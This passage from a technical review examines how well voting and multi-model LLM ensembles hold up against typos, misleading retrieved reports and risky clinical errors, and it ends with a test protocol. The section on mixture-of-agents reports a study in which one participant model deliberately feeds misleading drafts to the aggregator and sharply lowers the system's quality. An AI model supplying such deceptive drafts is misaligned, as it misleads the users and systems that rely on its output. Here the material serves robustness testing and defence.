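RobustAlpacaEval left out typos, although Romanou and colleagues found that typos and similar damage reduced the accuracy of recent commercial models more than paraphrases did. In *More Agents Helps but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists*, Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues (2025) tested whether voting protects against this kind of noise. They used six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters (two sizes each of Qwen3 and Gemma 3, plus Llama 3.1 and Mistral) and four sets of mathematics questions, from simple arithmetic to competition problems. Each model answered every question 25 times, and they took majority votes over 1, 2, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 of the answers. The "agents" in the title are these repeated samples from one model.

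The researchers altered the questions in three ways. They inserted random punctuation marks at three intensities, replaced words with real misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history, or added keyboard typos to important words. The figures below are averages over the six models, calculated from the published results. Differences between figures were calculated before rounding.

| Version of the question | One answer | Vote over ten | Gap to clean, one answer | Gap to clean, vote over ten |
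|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 68.8% | 79.0% | – | – |
| Punctuation, 10% | 67.3% | 76.9% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Punctuation, 30% | 66.0% | 75.8% | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Punctuation, 50% | 65.2% | 74.7% | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Keyboard slips | 66.9% | 76.3% | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Wikipedia misspellings | 60.6% | 70.2% | 8.1 | 8.8 |

Voting raised accuracy by nine to ten points on every version, but it didn't close the gap between clean and altered questions. Models made 26% more errors on questions with Wikipedia misspellings than on clean ones with one answer per question, and 42% more with ten votes. The table stops at ten because three of the 20-sample figures for the smaller Gemma model are identical to other models' figures, apparently through a copying error. For the other five models, the average gap between clean and misspelled questions was 7.3 points with one sample and 7.9 with 20.

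Alavi and colleagues conclude that five to ten samples largely neutralise punctuation noise, but this is true only in comparison with a single answer to the clean question. With the same number of votes on the clean and noisy questions, the gap between them grew slightly at all three noise intensities, probably because every sample starts from the same damaged text. A system could correct the spelling first, or draw some drafts from a corrected copy, but the experiment didn't test either.

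Some alterations may also change what a question asks. The inserted marks include "!", which means factorial in mathematics, and one published example has it directly before the unknown k. A person should check altered questions as carefully as they check paraphrases.

The study also reports an attack success rate, the share of correctly answered clean questions that the system gets wrong after they are altered. For the Wikipedia misspellings, this rate typically stayed above 10% even with 25 samples. The paper describes the rate as falling with more samples in one passage but as almost stable in the conclusion.

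Like a worst-case score, this measure needs a baseline. If a system answers 80 of 100 clean questions correctly and gets six of those 80 wrong on a second run, an alteration that had no effect would still have a success rate of 6/80, or 7.5%. Researchers can measure this baseline by running the clean questions twice, then subtract it from the measured success rate.

### Rare failures behind a better average

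An accuracy score treats all wrong answers as equally bad. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) classified them by their consequences. They assembled 200 text-based multiple-choice radiology questions, and a radiologist labelled the wrong options. A high-risk error could plausibly lead to significant harm, delay or mismanagement if someone acted on it. An unsafe answer, a narrower category, directly supports an unsafe diagnosis or recommendation.

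They tested majority voting on eight models, most of which answered each question 20 times. Each cell gives the percentage for a single greedy answer, then for the vote.

| Input | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 79.3 → 80.0 | 9.4 → 9.1 | 1.1 → 1.1 |
| With retrieved reference text | 80.8 → 81.2 | 7.4 → 6.9 | 1.1 → 1.1 |
| With a clinician's explanation and one distracting sentence | 94.5 → 94.6 | 2.8 → 2.8 | 0.3 → 0.2 |

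Averaged over all models and inputs, every measure changed by less than half a percentage point. The unsafe-answer rate was 1.1%, or about two questions in 200, so the test could not have detected a small improvement in it. But the high-risk errors hardly changed either, because the samples usually agreed, even on most of these errors. When the models saw the question alone, their agreement score averaged 96.7, where 100 means that all samples agree. On 6.9% of the questions, they gave a risky wrong answer with a score of at least 80, which accounts for about three-quarters of the high-risk errors. A vote can't correct these, and a rule that sends disagreements to a doctor would miss most of them.

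Combining different models didn't solve the problem. Four teams of three models answered by vote, and on average they did slightly worse than their best member on accuracy and high-risk errors. In one team of large models with retrieved text, all three chose the same wrong option on 9.0% of the questions, which accounted for more than two-thirds of the team's errors. Each model would have been wrong on those questions by itself, so the team adds only a misleading appearance of agreement, although Wind and colleagues call these shared errors a new failure mode that teams introduce.

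Fifteen of the 200 questions accounted for nearly half of the high-risk errors when all 34 models in the study saw the questions alone, and each of the fifteen misled more than half of the models. A random sample of 50 questions would contain only about four of them. A developer who finds such questions should keep them in a permanent test set and rerun it after every change to the system.

Wind and colleagues also tested a more elaborate pipeline that searches a radiology reference in several steps and writes an evidence report for the models to read. Compared with ordinary retrieval, it raised accuracy from 76.0% to 78.1% but also raised the rate of confident, risky errors from 5.7% to 8.0%.

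Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) studied a pipeline of this kind in *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*. They gave 169 radiology questions to 34 models, with and without the report. For each question, every model received the same report.

| Measure | Without report | With report |
|---|---|---|
| Mean share of models that were right | 74% | 81% |
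| Median share of models that were right | 79% | 94% |
| Median disagreement (entropy, 0 = all agree) | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Questions on which the most common answer was right | 153 | 149 |

The models became more accurate and more consistent with one another, but in rare cases accuracy collapsed. In the worst case, the share of models that were right fell by 79 percentage points, so about 27 of the 34 were led away from the right answer. A vote over all 34 models would have answered four fewer questions correctly with the report than without it. A drop that small could be chance, but the seven-point rise in average accuracy clearly did not carry over to the vote.

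The likely explanation is that weaker models gained the most. Ministral-8B rose from 91 right answers to 128, while DeepSeek-R1 fell from 148 to 142. Without the report, voting could already override many of the weak models' errors, so correcting those errors added little. But a misleading report can affect strong and weak models at once, much as misleading wording in a question affects every draft.

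Counting severe failures also requires people to agree on which failures are severe. In this study, three radiology specialists rated the severity of the wrong options, and their agreement was barely above chance (κ = 0.02, where 1 is perfect agreement). A developer should have at least two experts rate the same errors, and should settle the definitions of severity before using the ratings to accept or reject a system.

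With usable ratings, a developer can explicitly weigh a better average against rare failures. Suppose a change fixes 20 minor errors per 1,000 questions but adds one severe error. The change is worthwhile only if one severe error does less harm than 20 minor ones. The test must also be large enough to find rare failures. If a system has no severe failures on n independent questions, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/n. This limit is 1.5% for 200 questions, and lowering it below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Extra runs or wordings of the same 200 questions don't count as new questions, because their failures tend to occur together.

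### One misleading draft

In *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025) examined mixture-of-agents systems in which a participant deliberately supplies misleading drafts. Their system of seven models in three layers, with Llama 3.1 70B as the aggregator, reached a length-corrected win rate of 49.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0. One deceptive participant reduced the win rate to 37.9%, erasing nearly all of the gain from using a mixture.

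In a separate reading-comprehension test, misleading drafts lowered the accuracy of aggregators of every size. Larger ones resisted better, though the 405-billion-parameter Llama did only slightly better than the 70-billion one. Wolf and colleagues report that defences which filter the drafts without labelled examples recovered most of the lost performance.

Deliberate deception mainly concerns systems that use models run by other organisations. But a faulty update or a failed search can also produce a confident wrong draft, so a developer should know how much damage such a draft can do. The losses in this study are probably larger than those an accidental error would cause.

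In a majority vote, replacing one draft can reduce the leading answer's margin by at most two, by moving a vote from it to the runner-up. An answer that leads by three or more votes is therefore safe against any single bad draft, provided that the other drafts were written independently. There is no such limit when an aggregator writes a new answer, because one persuasive draft can influence the whole answer.

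### Weighting methods that aim at robustness

A system can also give less weight to models that appear unreliable. *Harnessing Consistency for Robust Test-Time LLM Ensemble* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this, called CoRE, for systems that average several models' next-token probabilities to write a single answer. Different models divide text into different tokens, so the software has to match their vocabularies, and a wrong match can corrupt the answer. In one example, a mismatched token turned the correct answer "epinephrine" into "epineph rine".

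One model serves as the main model and the others assist it. If an assisting model gives a token probability p and the average over all models is p*, CoRE multiplies p by

exp(−|p − p*| / σ)

with σ = 0.5 by default. A token that the assisting model rates at 0.9 when the average is 0.5 is multiplied by 0.45, while a difference of only 0.05 gives a factor of 0.90. CoRE then weights each model as a whole, favouring models that are confident and close to the average.

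CoRE raised the average score by 1.3 points with two models and 2.8 with three, across six benchmarks and four existing ways of merging probabilities. Corrupting 20% of the token matches lowered scores by 4.25 points on average without CoRE and by 0.38 with it.

These results are experimental, and CoRE offers no formal guarantee. It assumes that a model far from the average is probably wrong. This works for an isolated fault, but when most models share an error, CoRE reduces the influence of the one that is right. The noise tests damaged the merging process, not the questions, so they don't show whether CoRE helps with misspelled or misleading prompts. CoRE also needs token probabilities, which rules out closed commercial models.

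The Robust Satisficing Ensemble does have a mathematical guarantee, but for a narrower problem. Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, combine classifiers, models that assign probabilities to a fixed list of labels. Each classifier gets a fixed weight. The developer chooses τ, an acceptable average error on reference data. Let R(w, q) be the average error with weights w when the labels occur in proportions q, and let D(q, q₀) measure how far q is from the reference proportions q₀. The fragility κ is the smallest number for which

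R(w, q) ≤ τ + κ · D(q, q₀) for every q

The method looks for the weights with the lowest κ, so that error grows as slowly as possible when the mix of labels changes. The error is the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the right answer. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

Suppose a spam filter has an average error of 0.30 on spam and 0.06 on legitimate email. If half of the reference emails are spam, the overall error is 0.18. With τ = 0.20, κ is about 0.35. If the share of spam rises to 80%, D is 0.19 and the guarantee limits the error to 0.27, while the actual error would be 0.25.

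The calculation assumes that only the proportions change and that emails within each category stay the same. If spammers reword their messages and the error on spam rises to 0.50, the overall error becomes 0.41 and the limit no longer holds. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover reworded questions, and because it limits only the average error, it doesn't protect any individual user. It also requires enough labelled data to estimate the error for each label accurately.

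*Good Enough is Better* (ICML 2026), a conference abstract on the same method, reports successful tests, including some on generative tasks. Those results may be useful evidence, but the theory Cetinkaya and colleagues present applies to classifiers and doesn't extend to an aggregator that writes free-form answers.

### A test protocol

The following test suits a system with four drafts and one aggregator. It uses 200 questions with known answers, each in five checked wordings and one misspelled version. The developer should run the system five times on each of these six versions, for 6,000 runs in total, and save all 24,000 drafts. At the small-model prices assumed earlier, all four steps cost about $35, not counting the marking.

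1. **Accuracy by wording.** Report accuracy separately for each version, for both the system and its single drafts. Then calculate the worst-case score over the five wordings, with repeated runs of one wording as the baseline.

2. **Share of questions made worse.** For each version of each question, compare how often the system is right in its five runs with how often its 20 single drafts are right. Count the cases where the system is at least 40 percentage points worse. To estimate how many of these are chance, compare five randomly chosen drafts with the other fifteen in the same way. Have two people read the flagged answers and rate their severity.

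3. **One bad draft.** Replace one saved draft with a plausible wrong answer to the same question and run only the aggregator again. As a control, replace the same draft with another ordinary one. The difference in accuracy shows how much harm the wrong answer does. Report it separately for sets in which most of the other drafts were right and sets in which few were.

4. **The aggregator alone.** Have the aggregator answer every version without drafts, as in the test for choosing an aggregator. If it scores higher alone on the worst wordings, the drafts are lowering the minimum.
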